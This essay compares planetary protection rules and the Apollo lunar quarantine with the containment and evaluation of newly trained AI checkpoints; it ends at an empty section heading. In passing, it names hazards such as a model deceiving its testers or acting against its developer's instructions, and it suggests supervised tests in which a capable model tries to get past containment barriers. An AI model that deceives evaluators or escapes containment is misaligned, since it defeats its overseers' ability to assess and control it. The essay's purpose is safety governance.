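# Planetary protection rules for returned samples, and what they offer for handling untested AI checkpoints

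## Returned samples and new checkpoints: two cases of unknown hazard

Planetary protection is the set of rules that keep Earth life off other worlds and possible alien life away from Earth. The strictest rules cover rock and soil that spacecraft bring back from places that might have life. Nobody can know in advance how dangerous such a sample is, so the rules require a space agency to seal it, test it under containment, and only then decide whether any of it may leave. AI developers face a related decision about what anyone may do with a newly trained model before it has been tested.

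### Planetary protection and its legal footing

Forward contamination occurs when a mission carries Earth organisms or chemicals to another body, or into a sample taken there. It mainly threatens science, because a microbe from a Florida assembly hall could later be mistaken for Martian life. Back contamination is harm to people and ecosystems on Earth from living or active material that a mission brings back. The problem of handling untested AI checkpoints is more like back contamination.

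Planetary protection rules are based on Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It requires states to explore other bodies without causing their "harmful contamination" or bringing back extraterrestrial matter that causes "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth", and to adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary. The treaty does not define "harmful", "adverse" or "appropriate", and it prescribes no laboratory, test or waiting period. Article VI also makes each state responsible for the space activities of its private companies, which it must authorise and supervise.

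The detail comes from the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body. Its Panel on Planetary Protection reviews published research and recommends changes to a written policy. The panel's members include people from NASA and from the European, Chinese, Japanese and Indian space agencies. COSPAR (2026), the current version, describes the policy as "voluntary and non-legally binding". States are therefore legally bound only by a text that contains very little detail. COSPAR recommends that agencies share their planetary protection plans before launch and report on their procedures within six months after it, but it has no power to stop a mission. The policy takes effect when national agencies write it into their own requirements.

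COSPAR sorts missions into five categories, according to where they go and what they do there. Samples from the Moon can return without restriction, but samples from Mars fall under Restricted Earth return, which requires containment until scientists have tested or sterilised them. Forward contamination also matters, because an Earth microbe carried to Mars and back could be mistaken for alien life in the laboratory. COSPAR warns that such a false positive could keep the sample in containment and make the rules for every later mission needlessly strict.

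### Where Mars sample return stands

Nobody has yet brought rock back from Mars, but NASA has started collecting it. Its Perseverance rover landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021 with 43 sample tubes and had filled 33 of them by July 2025. One holds a piece of a rock called Cheyava Falls, which contains organic matter and iron-rich minerals that on Earth are usually a sign of microbes, according to Scientific American's *Mars sample that may contain evidence of life might never come home*. NASA once expected to have the samples on Earth by 2030 for just under $6 billion. An independent review then warned that the cost might reach $11 billion and the return might slip to 2040.

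In January 2026 the US Congress ended funding for Mars Sample Return. The House passed the spending bill by 397 votes to 28 on 8 January, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15 a week later. The bill instead provides $110 million for a new project, Mars Future Missions, to develop technology that a later retrieval could use, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026). The European Space Agency, which had been developing the spacecraft to carry the tubes from Mars orbit to Earth, was reconsidering its own Mars plans as a result, Aerospace America reported.

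NASA has since reopened the question. A strategy team will start work in January 2027 and should recommend a new way to fetch the tubes by the end of that year, according to *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026). *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026) reports that the subcommittee supports the idea only as a rehearsal for human missions to Mars. The subcommittee's November funding proposal is not law.

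China will therefore probably bring back samples from Mars first. Its Tianwen-3 mission should launch around 2028 and return around 2031 with at least 500 grams, a figure China's space agency gave in April, according to CGTN (2026). The lander will scoop up surface material and drill as deep as two metres, according to Scientific American's *How China Could Win the Race to Return Rocks from Mars*. Material from that depth has been partly shielded from surface radiation, which makes it both more valuable to biologists and harder to presume sterile. The mission's chief scientist, Hou Zengqian, said in Xinhua's *Chief scientist of China's Tianwen-3 mission says search for signs of life* (2026) that by September 2026 engineers were developing prototypes and scientists expected to finalise the landing site by the end of the year.

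The samples will go to a planetary protection laboratory in the eastern city of Hefei, where staff will unseal them, sterilise material and assess the biological risk. An official of the organisation that will help to run the laboratory said that China will follow COSPAR's policy, according to Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (2026). The laboratory was still a plan in August 2026. Hou calls it the world's first of its kind, though NASA's Lunar Receiving Laboratory did comparable work on Moon rock in 1969. Japan also has a mission on the way, but its target is the largest moon of Mars rather than the planet, according to Live Science's *World's first round-trip mission to Mars has launched*.

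### How a checkpoint comes to exist

A large AI model consists of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. At the start of a training run these are more or less random and the model produces gibberish. The developer's computers then feed it a batch of text, compare its prediction of each next fragment with the fragment that really follows, and work out an average error, which engineers call the loss, L. They then shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

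new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of L)

Here η is a small step size, and the gradient is how much L would change if each weight changed slightly. The computers repeat this step many times over weeks or months.

The training software periodically saves the weights to disk, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Engineers originally saved checkpoints so that they could resume training from the last copy after a hardware failure instead of starting again. But every checkpoint is also a complete model that anyone with the weights can run.

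The last checkpoint of this phase is good at continuing text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Further training, on worked examples and on tasks where the software rewards success, turns it into an assistant or an agent that carries out long jobs with tools. This training produces more checkpoints, and the developer puts some of them through evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The developer then begins internal deployment, using the model for its own work, and finally releases the model to the public if it decides to. These stages can overlap, because some evaluations take place in the middle of a training run and internal use can begin while others are still going on.

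The hazard of a newly saved checkpoint is partly unknown because training does not measure hazard. Training lowers the loss, an average over all the training data, and a model can become much better at finding software flaws while that average barely changes. Inspecting the weights gives only limited help because researchers cannot yet identify all of a model's abilities from them, so they have to run the model and observe what it does. The results depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test. A capable model looks weak when it is given a poor prompt or lacks the right tools. Further training may also add abilities that no test of the earlier checkpoint could have found.

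The developer does know something about a new checkpoint, though. It chose the training data, knows how much computation went into the run, and usually has test results from the previous model, whereas no space agency has had a previous Mars sample to go by.

### Unknown existence, unknown kind, unknown size

"Unknown hazard" can mean that people do not know whether a hazard exists, what kind of harm it would do, or how large the harm could be. They may lack one of these facts and still know the others. For example, they may not know whether a buried wartime bomb is a dud, but they know what kind of harm a live one would do and roughly how much. The distinction matters because each unknown needs a different kind of test.

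In the 1960s, no one knew whether the Moon harboured life. Scientists at a 1964 US National Academy of Sciences conference agreed that the risk from lunar samples was real and the consequences possibly profound, according to the historian Dagomar Degroot, cited in the Deccan Herald. From their knowledge of disease on Earth, they had a fairly definite idea of the kind of hazard, a microorganism that survives the trip and multiplies, but they could say almost nothing about how much harm it might do. John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, has said that "we would have been toast" if the Apollo 11 capsule had carried lunar organisms able to reproduce in the ocean. COSPAR now places the Moon among the bodies that, by scientific consensus, have no life of their own, so the kind and size of the hazard are no longer in doubt either.

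For Mars, all three gaps remain open. Cheyava Falls has made past life more plausible, but traces of something that died billions of years ago could not spread as a living organism could. The kind of hazard is less certain than it seemed for the Moon. Hou told Xinhua that his team is looking for traces similar to early life on Earth while allowing for "unknown forms of life" that arose through Mars's own history. COSPAR's policy requires biohazard testing or a proven sterilisation process before any portion of an unsterilised sample leaves containment, yet COSPAR concedes in a note to the policy that a universal biohazard test "might not be credible" until scientists have looked for evidence of life in the samples. They can develop more realistic protocols once they have a specific life form to study. A laboratory cannot test properly for a kind of harm that nobody can describe, and any estimate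 of the harm's size is a guess while its kind is unknown.

With a new checkpoint from a leading developer's largest training run, by contrast, there is little doubt that some hazard exists. The model will very probably write code, find security flaws and answer technical questions at least as well as the one before it, and those abilities are dangerous in the wrong hands. It is less certain whether some specific hazards exist, such as a tendency to deceive the people who test it. The kind of hazard is partly known. Developers work from lists of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or action against the developer's instructions. They could draw up these lists because people already do most of these things and earlier models showed the beginnings of them, though the lists may be incomplete. Developers know least about the size of the hazard, including how far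 the new model's abilities exceed the old one's and how much harm it could do with better tools or with many people using it at once.

This limits what a developer can borrow from planetary protection, which starts by asking whether any life is present. The answer can be no, and that finding eventually led to the lifting of restrictions for the Moon. Tests of a capable checkpoint will rarely give such a clear result, because they measure how capable it is, and someone has to decide how much capability is too much.

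### Earlier writing on the comparison

Very few people have compared the handling of returned samples with the handling of new AI models. Two published remarks come close, but neither proposes a quarantine for checkpoints.

The first is Degroot's. In a 2023 paper in the history of science journal *Isis*, he used NASA's archives to show that officials knew their lunar quarantine would probably fail against a real germ and told the public otherwise. In a single sentence with no AI example, the Deccan Herald article paraphrases him as seeing the same habit of playing down existential risks in favour of smaller, more likely ones in climate change, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence. The archival evidence supports his point about Apollo, but the extension to AI is an informed opinion. It also needs some adjusting, since large AI developers write quite openly about catastrophic risk. His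 finding that officials publicly expressed confidence in a safeguard they knew to be weak would apply to these developers more closely.

A forum essay, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (2026), covers AI in far more detail but deals with a different part of Apollo, its flight testing. NASA flew Apollo 7 to 10 as a sequence of trials, each with its own criteria for success, and halted the programme for twenty months after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The essay contrasts this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers had come to accept damage to the booster seals because earlier flights had survived it. It argues that AI shows the Challenger pattern, and its main example is Anthropic's disclosure that it used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation. The essay proposes, among other things,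 an independent body with authority to halt progress and at least sixty business days for outside evaluators.

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* states that NASA never redefined a milestone to suit the schedule, but in 1968 the agency sent Apollo 8 to the Moon ahead of the lunar module's first crewed test because the module was late. This error does not undermine the case for staged tests and independent review. A larger difficulty is that a flight test checks a machine against requirements its engineers wrote down, and they know most of the ways it can fail. The essay omits the quarantine, where NASA had to handle material that nobody had designed. A checkpoint resembles both the machine and the quarantined material, since a company makes it on purpose but cannot say in full what it has made.

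## The Apollo quarantine, from first plans to its end

NASA has fully quarantined people, spacecraft and rock to prevent back-contamination on three missions, Apollo 11 and 12 in 1969 and Apollo 14 in 1971. In a NASA presentation, Pugel (2017) describes them as the agency's first attempts at what COSPAR now classes as Restricted Earth return. The Moon turned out to be lifeless, so the missions never tested the barriers against a living organism. But the archives hold thorough records of what NASA planned at each stage and what went wrong.

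### How quarantine became a requirement

The Space Science Board, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, warned NASA about lunar organisms in 1960 and again in 1962, with little effect. In February 1964, engineers at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston proposed a single clean room, about ten feet square, where the boxes of Moon rock could be opened without Earth's dirt getting on the rock. Within months the plan had grown into a $9 million laboratory, but according to *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001), it still had no barrier to stop anything from getting out.

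The Academy's conference of 29 and 30 July 1964 changed that. Officials from the health, agriculture and wildlife services met with NASA and concluded that nobody could rationally rule out life on the Moon. They advised NASA to isolate the astronauts, the spacecraft and the samples at once, to hold the crew for at least three weeks, and to examine the samples behind "absolute biological barriers". Yet according to Deccan Herald, they judged quarantine both necessary and futile, since people would probably fail to contain a microbe and could at best slow its release until scientists had a countermeasure. Both can be true because a leaky quarantine still gives scientists time if someone notices the organism early, though very little if the first leak is into the sea.

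The conference also warned that negative results would not prove the Moon lifeless. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of lunar exploration (Compton, 1989), records that a reader in Houston pencilled "Like witches" beside that sentence. The joke is apt because quarantine can never end if a rule demands proof of absence. Somebody therefore has to decide how much negative evidence is enough.

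In September 1965 NASA and the US Public Health Service discussed whether anything could live on the Moon. Elbert King, a NASA geologist, argued that the lunar surface was about as sterile an environment as anyone could design, with no air or water, fierce ultraviolet light and extreme temperatures. James Goddard, head of the Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, asked whether anyone could be certain that nothing survived in a sheltered spot, and nobody could. The health officials then told NASA that they would not let the astronauts into the United States if the agency handled them like earlier crews. A month later Owen Maynard, a division chief in Houston, told his engineers not to use weight, cost or schedule as excuses, and to assume that they were "morally obligated to prevent any possible contamination of the earth".

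### The committee and its powers

The government set up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination early in 1966 to oversee the quarantine. Five of its eleven original members came from NASA and three from the Public Health Service, including the chairman, David Sencer. The Department of Agriculture, the Department of the Interior and the National Academy of Sciences had one member each. NASA had wanted an "advisory" committee, but the regulators had the word removed from the title and asked for final approval of anything that affected containment.

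The two sides took more than eighteen months to agree. Under the compromise they signed in August 1967, the regulators kept their legal powers, such as the power to refuse the astronauts entry, but promised not to use them without a unanimous recommendation from the agencies on the committee. NASA was one of those agencies, so it could block their use. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might weaken containment, unless mission safety required it.

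Historians of the programme disagree about how much authority the committee had. *Biomedical Results of Apollo* (Johnston, Dietlein and Berry, 1975), NASA's official medical account, describes it as purely advisory, while Compton writes that it could impose its requirements. The text of the agreement favours the advisory reading. In practice the committee had more influence than a purely advisory body, because NASA wanted the regulators' certificate before it flew and a public refusal would have been very embarrassing. But refusing became harder as the launch approached. Wolf Vishniac, the biologist who represented the Academy, wrote that Apollo was "moving at a pace which we can not stop".

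### The laboratory and the 21-day rule

Congress did not fund the Lunar Receiving Laboratory until August 1966, when it approved $8.1 million of the $9.1 million NASA had requested. George Mueller, NASA's head of manned space flight, had already admitted to Congress that the agency should have identified the need in 1961. Builders finished the laboratory in September 1967, leaving less than two years to equip it, staff it and get it working.

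The laboratory had two barriers. Staff opened the sample boxes in a vacuum chamber and did most other work in gastight cabinets, reaching in through sealed gloves. The rooms around the cabinets formed the second barrier. Fans kept them at a lower pressure than the air outside, so air would leak inwards through any crack. Filters and incinerators treated the air from the cabinets, and steam sterilised the liquid waste. Geologists wanted air to leak outwards instead, because air flowing inwards can carry Earth's dirt onto the rock.

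The crew's quarantine lasted 21 days, counted from their exposure on the Moon. Johnston and colleagues explain that the committee based this figure on plant and animal diseases on Earth. Most disease agents produce visible symptoms within 21 days of infecting a host, and most of those that cause epidemics spread to another host sooner. The choice was sensible without other data, but it covered only what was typical of known diseases. Rabies, for instance, often takes one to three months to cause symptoms. An organism that attacked crops or plankton might never make an astronaut ill, so the rule depended on separate tests of the rock, for which NASA allowed 50 to 80 days.

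### Rehearsals and certification

During the first rehearsals, in October 1968, many gloves failed in ways that would have broken containment in a real mission. In December an inspection team under John Hodge listed 140 deficiencies and called the laboratory's management "generally sloppy". The laboratory's manager, the physicist Persa Bell, made clear that he considered quarantine a waste of time and money. He and the doctor in charge of quarantine had almost stopped speaking to each other.

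A full rehearsal in March 1969 lasted nearly four weeks. According to Carter, no laboratory in the building finished its work without at least one break in containment, and in a real mission the faults would have sent almost everyone there into quarantine. On 7 April, little more than three months before the launch, Sencer told NASA's administrator that the regulators could not certify the laboratory without drastic changes, and listed 22 problems to fix.

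Nobody ever tested whether the building could hold a live germ. Hodge had suggested trying it with the microbe that causes Q fever, which seldom kills but can sicken people for days. NASA's managers objected strongly, and the committee also advised against it, since a leak could have incapacitated much of Houston. They used harmless stand-ins instead, which made the test weaker, as Syfy reports from Degroot's research. Their caution was understandable, because the laboratory had just failed its rehearsals. But they refused because the barriers might leak, and they were soon supposed to rely on the same barriers to hold something that could be far worse.

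The committee certified the laboratory on 5 June, about six weeks before launch. A team had inspected it in late May, but nobody went back to check that NASA had made the changes the team asked for. Instead, the heads of the test areas signed certificates of their own readiness, the last of them less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down. A senior manager whom NASA had brought in as temporary director declared the June rehearsal a success, but technical staff found it as unsatisfactory as the one in March, according to the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002).

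### Apollo 11, from the lunar surface to Houston

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969 in the lunar module, while Michael Collins stayed in orbit in the command module, the capsule that would take all three home. NASA's first barrier was to leave the lunar dust behind. The two men were to brush down their suits, throw away equipment they no longer needed and vacuum the lunar module. During the transfer they would keep the command module at a slightly higher pressure, so that gas flowed away from it. On the way home the crew would vacuum again while fans drove the air through canisters of lithium hydroxide, which absorbs carbon dioxide and, according to NASA's studies, would also trap particles the size of bacteria. Under an earlier plan, Armstrong and Aldrin would have taken off their suits and bagged them before the transfer. The Apollo 10 crew warned that the two men might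 hit a window or another fragile part in the cramped cabin, and the committee agreed to drop the step.

The Apollo 11 crew followed the cleaning routine and saw very little loose material in the lunar module, according to Carter. But Armstrong and Aldrin were exposed to the dust as soon as they took off their helmets. Armstrong said it smelled faintly of wet gunpowder. The National Research Council calls the plan to vacuum the capsule ineffectual. Even perfect cleaning of the cabin would have come too late to protect the two men, so from then on NASA had to contain the crew.

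The original plan was to keep the capsule shut after landing. A crane would lift it onto an aircraft carrier with the men inside, and they would walk through a plastic tunnel into an isolation unit. In October 1966 NASA found that no carrier in the US fleet had a deck crane rated to lift the occupied capsule in high seas. Recovery staff also feared dropping it. They decided that the astronauts would climb out in the water instead.

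At 10,000 feet, a valve opened the capsule's cabin to the atmosphere to protect the crew from carbon dioxide poisoning, according to *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not*. NASA judged a 30-pound filter for this valve too heavy. The committee also wanted a filter on the ventilation system that ran after splashdown. Deke Slayton, the former astronaut who directed flight crew operations, replied that it would make the cabin unbearable within ten to twelve minutes. Sencer protested that the plan "violates the concept of containment". According to Compton, the committee had considered recommending a delay, but instead asked for a filter on later missions, and on the first only if fitting it would not delay the launch.

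On 24 July the capsule came down in the Pacific less than thirteen miles from the carrier USS Hornet. Swimmers threw in isolation garments, zipped coveralls with respirators that filtered the air the astronauts breathed out. They sprayed disinfectant around the vents and the hatch and then over the astronauts as they emerged. Meanwhile, the cabin was open to the air and sea. The crew later found salt water inside the garments, which suggests leaks. For Apollo 12 the committee dropped the coveralls and let the crew wear flight suits and respirators.

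A helicopter took the men to the Hornet, where they walked across the hangar deck into the mobile quarantine facility, a converted travel trailer with filtered exhaust air and lower pressure inside than out. President Nixon stayed away until they were shut in, and a helicopter stood ready to fly him off the ship in case of a leak. A serious leak would have kept the Hornet at sea for the whole quarantine. The trailer seems to have worked as planned. The ship carried it to Hawaii, an aircraft flew it to Houston, and early on 27 July the crew moved into the laboratory with the doctor and the technician who had shared the trailer with them. The first samples had arrived by air two days earlier.

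According to Johnston and colleagues, the programme's guidelines put saving human life ahead of maintaining quarantine in the laboratory. Staff would therefore have let people out in a serious fire and taken a critically ill astronaut to hospital, whether or not they recognised the illness. A severe lunar infection would have been such an emergency, so following the rule would have broken quarantine in the case quarantine was meant for. Compton found no sign that anyone objected, and suggests this shows how small people really thought the risk was.

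No one fell ill. The committee met on 10 August and authorised release for one o'clock the next morning, but the impatient astronauts walked out at nine on the evening of the 10th. Tests on the rock had not finished, so the committee asked doctors to keep watching the men until the tests were complete. The laboratory began to distribute samples to outside scientists on 12 September.

### Leaks in the laboratory, and what the public heard

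On 25 July a photographic technician who was already in quarantine picked up a film magazine that Aldrin had dropped on the Moon and found his hand black with dust. On 1 August a glove on the vacuum system ruptured, and two technicians had to join the astronauts in quarantine. Four days later an autoclave, a machine that sterilises equipment with steam, leaked and exposed four more people. Workers also found smaller faults on several other days, including torn cabinet gloves and bubbling drains.

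Carter and Compton both count six laboratory workers sent into quarantine. Degroot (2023), in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*, counts 24 workers exposed and quarantined in the weeks after the crew returned. The Deccan Herald article that reports his figure gives no breakdown. He may be including people who were already in isolation, such as the photographic technician, whom the older histories leave out. Even six is a poor result for three weeks' work, but the higher number should not be treated as settled until the two counts are reconciled.

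Degroot found that inspections and tests had already shown that glove boxes and autoclaves cracked, leaked or flooded. Both exposures in August came from these kinds of equipment.

NASA's public statements gave a different impression. In 1966 its deputy administrator, Robert Seamans, assured Congress that "we, of course, must not take any risks". In late 1968, the same year Hodge reported 140 deficiencies, officials told reporters that NASA was taking every precaution. NASA announced the film incident about ten hours after it happened, but Degroot concludes that the containment failures were "largely hidden from the public".

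Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that glove leaks sent a few technicians into quarantine, but maintain that the leaks never compromised the containment of the crew, the samples or other exposed material. That is defensible only if containment means the outer wall of the laboratory, since the exposed workers stayed inside it. The claim also leaves out the capsule, which had already released cabin air into the atmosphere. Richard Johnston had a stake in the answer, because in April 1969 NASA had put him in charge of getting the laboratory certified.

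### Tests on animals, plants and cultures

The staff also had to find out whether the rock was dangerous. Baylor College of Medicine in Houston drafted a test plan of more than 500 pages, and geologists complained that it would use up too much of the sample. Vishniac proposed testing only for infectious organisms that posed a clear danger, because he thought any lunar organisms would eventually reach Earth's biosphere if exploration continued. The committee adopted the idea and also chose to rely on a few well-understood species instead of many obscure ones. By June 1967 it had calculated that the tests needed 1.2 kilograms, or 5 percent of an expected load of 24 kilograms.

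The plan included cultures with and without oxygen, plants, eggs, tissue cultures, amphibians, invertebrates, and normal and germ-free animals. A germ-free mouse grows up without microbes of its own, so any that appear after exposure should be easy to notice. Silicon Canals' *When Apollo 11 splashed down in the Pacific in 1969*, a popular account, describes technicians grinding rock into a slurry, injecting it into germ-free mice, Japanese quail and oysters, and exposing cockroaches, houseflies, brown shrimp and various plants to the dust. The biological tests were to take 30 days, or 60 if significant numbers of microbes turned up in the sample, according to NASA's *Apollo Lunar Quarantine Program*, a set of slides by former laboratory staff.

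Scientists found no infectious organism. Some plants grew faster with lunar dust, probably because it supplied mineral nutrients. In early 1970, bacteria died within ten hours of contact with soil from below the lunar surface. This led to headlines about an unknown killer, though a chemical effect would explain the deaths equally well.

How much could a negative result show? Suppose the 24 kilograms contained n separate clumps of living cells, scattered at random, and technicians tested 5 percent of the material. Each clump had a 95 percent chance of being in the part they did not test, so

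chance of missing every clump = 0.95ⁿ

With ten clumps, the chance of missing all of them is about 60 percent. It would take 59 clumps to raise the chance of including at least one to 95 percent. The calculation also assumes that the tests would detect any clump in the tested portion. They might detect a fast-growing germ in a suitable host, but they used only terrestrial species under terrestrial conditions. They could have missed an organism that needed a different host or different conditions to grow, or one that took three months to cause disease.

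NASA's planners accepted some of these gaps deliberately. They excluded species without good baseline data, because nobody could have told an effect of the dust from ordinary ill health. They also left toxicity out of the definition of a hazard, because a poison in the rock could hurt the people who handled it but could not multiply and spread.

Contamination from Earth adds another problem. Rummel, in his preface to Meltzer's *When Biospheres Collide* (2011), points out that people are bathed in Earth organisms, which makes a negative result in a search for life nearly impossible to obtain, let alone interpret. The Apollo 12 crew, for example, brought back a camera from Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had been on the Moon for more than two years, and laboratory staff found living bacteria inside. They concluded that a technician had breathed on the camera before launch and that the bacteria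 had survived on the Moon. But the bacteria could also have come from the staff who examined it in Houston. A laboratory that cannot determine where a common mouth bacterium came from will also have trouble interpreting faint signs of an unknown organism.

### How crew quarantine ended

In January 1970 the committee reviewed the results from Apollo 11 and 12. The astronauts had stayed healthy and the test species were unharmed. The samples also showed what conditions on the Moon were like, and had probably been like for billions of years. The committee agreed to recommend an end to crew quarantine while the laboratory went on testing samples behind its barriers.

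The Space Science Board was slightly more cautious. In February it found no reason to drop quarantine for Apollo 13, which was going to the lunar highlands rather than the dark plains where the first two crews had landed. It agreed that later crews could skip quarantine unless their landing site was different enough to need it. Apollo 13 had to turn back after an explosion on board. NASA then kept the rule for Apollo 14 because its crew planned to take a deep core, and material from below the surface might differ from what earlier crews had brought home. The Apollo 14 crew and their samples proved harmless as well. On 26 April 1971 George Low, a senior NASA official, signed the decision to end the quarantine, and the crews of Apollo 15, 16 and 17 went straight home. The laboratory kept its careful handling procedures, but their purpose was now to protect the rock.

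This was a reasonable way to relax a rule. An outside board reviewed the committee's advice, and NASA asked before each flight whether the new material differed from what it had already tested. But the official conclusion went further than the evidence. Johnston and colleagues write that the programme established definitely that the Moon has no life, although participants at the 1964 conference had warned against drawing that conclusion from negative data. The biological tests covered a small part of the rock from three landing sites. The case for a lifeless Moon is so strong because it rests on both those tests and what geologists and chemists learned about how dry and hostile the Moon is.

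### The case for NASA

Many people involved thought the danger was practically zero. In March 1966 Mueller told Congress that the chance of bringing back anything deadly was one in a hundred million, and later that year he put it at one in a billion. Christopher Kraft, who ran flight operations, called the whole programme "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". But the physical risks to the crew were familiar. The astronaut Gus Grissom had nearly drowned in 1961 when his capsule sank. Engineers understandably refused to hoist three men by crane, or make them breathe stale air, because of germs that probably did not exist.

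But low odds alone do not settle the matter. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969. If a lunar organism would have killed them all, a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to 3.6 expected deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that lifting the closed capsule carried a 1 percent chance of killing the three astronauts, or 0.03 expected deaths. The lift would then have been worth it if it removed even 1 percent of the risk from lunar germs. NASA could have replied that it might not remove that much, since the capsule had already vented on the way down and the laboratory leaked. This is a better argument than the low odds, but making it would have meant admitting that the quarantine would not have worked. Mueller's figures are unreliable anyway, because they changed tenfold within months and nobody had the data to support either.

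A forum post, *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11*, is more generous to NASA. It stresses that organisms have often done great damage in places new to them, and that even a tiny chance of this was worth careful measures. Although most of its staff thought the danger imaginary, NASA built a laboratory, redesigned its recovery operations and isolated the three astronauts for three weeks. Some of those measures could have helped against a germ that spread only through close contact with a sick astronaut. NASA can fairly claim to have reduced the risk, but it had much less basis for telling the public that the risk was under control.

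### What a checkpoint procedure could check itself against

Readiness is the easiest point to check if an AI developer compares its own plans with Apollo's. NASA approved the last part of its laboratory when the astronauts were already on their way back, and by then nobody was going to refuse. A developer should have its containment working before a training run saves the first checkpoint that needs it. It can postpone that moment more freely than NASA could, because it decides when to start the run and can pause it.

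A developer can rehearse with a small, harmless model to test whether access controls work and whether staff follow instructions, but this won't show whether the barriers would hold against a much more capable model. NASA had to choose between rehearsing with harmless substitutes and with a germ that might cause an outbreak. A developer has an option in between. It can have the strongest model it has already evaluated try to get past the barriers, under supervision.

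Emergency exceptions need the same scrutiny as the main rule. NASA made its exceptions to save lives, but leaving a checkpoint unused for a few weeks will rarely endanger anyone, so a developer needs fewer of them. The developer should also check whether the hazard could trigger the exception, as a lunar infection would have done. For example, a company might allow staff to use an untested model to fight a serious cyberattack. If that model had helped cause the attack, the exception would give it wider access while the attack was under way.

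Apollo's inspectors were good at finding and recording faults, but the public heard mostly reassurance, and the committee that saw the reports could not stop the mission without NASA's consent. An AI developer can guard against giving the public a similarly incomplete account by letting someone outside the project compare its fault log with its public statements. The committee's lack of authority is harder to fix, because an outsider would need the power to keep a finished model out of use against the company's wishes.

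## Assigning a hazard category before any test

NASA and the health agencies were still arguing about whether Moon rock needed quarantine while engineers were building the rockets to fetch it. COSPAR now expects missions to be classified before launch. Nobody can examine the sample by then, so the classification depends on where the sample will come from and what scientists know about that body's history. Rocks with the same minerals can therefore get very different treatment if one is from the Moon and another from Mars.

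### Category V and its two classes

Every mission that returns samples belongs to Category V, in addition to the category it has for the outward journey. The rules protect the Moon as well as Earth so that astronauts can travel freely between the two. A space agency therefore can't avoid the rules by taking Mars rock to a lunar base. Dust that sticks to the spacecraft by accident also counts as a sample.

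Category V has two classes. If scientists agree that a body has no life of its own, missions returning from it fall under Unrestricted Earth return, and COSPAR places no planetary protection conditions on the trip home. All other missions fall by default under Restricted Earth return, which forbids a crash landing and requires containment of the sample and of any unsterilised hardware that touched the other body.

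The policy already sets the category for several bodies. Mercury, Venus and the Moon are unrestricted, as are asteroids whose rock was altered by heat but never melted into layers. The policy names Mars as restricted, so a Mars mission cannot avoid the restriction by arguing, for example, that pieces of Mars already reach Earth as meteorites. For comets, carbon-rich asteroids and icy worlds, mission scientists must answer six questions. COSPAR (2024), the previous version of the policy, applied these questions only to small bodies. The 2026 version extends them to icy worlds, but its glossary still lists two of these, Europa and Enceladus, as restricted alongside Mars. This inconsistency matters little for now, because both probably have oceans under their ice and nobody could confidently call them lifeless.

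### The six questions, and one asteroid that changes class

The six questions come from a 1998 report by the US National Research Council. Each is whether "the preponderance of scientific evidence" supports a fact that would make the sample safe, and the answer can be "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Containment is necessary only if all six answers are "no" or "uncertain".

As an example, the table gives the answers scientists might reach about Tavi, an invented asteroid ten kilometres wide, first from telescope observations and then after a probe has flown past.

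| Does the evidence indicate that... | From telescopes | After the flyby |
|---|---|---|
| Tavi never had liquid water? | No | No |
| it never had energy sources that life could use? | No | No |
| it never had enough organic matter, or equivalent carbon chemistry, to support life? | No | No |
| it got hotter than 160°C after its water disappeared? | Uncertain | **Yes** |
| it has received enough radiation to sterilise Earth life? | Uncertain | Uncertain |
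| equivalent material already reaches Earth naturally? | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| **Class** | **Restricted** | **Unrestricted** |

Telescopes show that Tavi is dark with organic matter and has clay minerals, which form in water. Radioactive decay would have warmed it early on and driven chemical reactions that microbes can live on. Radiation has probably sterilised the surface, but the mission plans to drill below it. Some meteorites look similar, though nobody has shown that they match. None of the assessment questions can be answered "yes", so the space agency has to design a sealed container and prepare a high-containment laboratory.

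The probe then finds that Tavi's clays have lost the water locked in their crystals, a change that takes several hundred degrees. Even clay that recent impacts dug up from deep inside has lost it. Any liquid water present after the heating would have formed fresh clay, and the probe detects none, so the heating must have come after the water had gone. The answer to the heat question becomes "yes". Although the other five answers are the same and nobody has touched the rock, the sample can now go straight to an ordinary laboratory.

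COSPAR does not explain why a single "yes" is enough, but the reason follows from the questions. To be a new living hazard, something on Tavi must have had water, energy and carbon, survived any later heat and radiation, and be new to Earth. If even one of these conditions fails, the hazard does not exist. If p₁ to p₆ are the chances that each condition holds, then

chance of a hazard ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, ..., p₆

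If scientists are 99.9 percent sure that the heat sterilised Tavi, the chance of a hazard is at most 0.1 percent, however wet and rich in carbon the asteroid once was. It would be a mistake to let the other five answers outweigh this one just because there are more of them.

The argument depends on how sure scientists are of a "yes". The policy does not define "preponderance of evidence", which in law means only that something is more likely than not. If scientists are 51 percent sure of a "yes", there is still up to a 49 percent chance of a hazard. Asking six questions also adds to the risk of a mistake. If a body did harbour life and each question had an independent 5 percent chance of a wrong "yes", the chance of at least one wrong "yes" would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. Real errors would not be independent, because several answers rely on the same observations, but the rule is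 still safe only if scientists reserve "yes" for strong evidence. The rule also assumes that alien life needs roughly what Earth life needs and dies of roughly the same things.

New data can also move a mission from unrestricted to restricted after launch. If its team then cannot ensure a safe return, COSPAR advises abandoning the sample.

### Three ways to class a checkpoint

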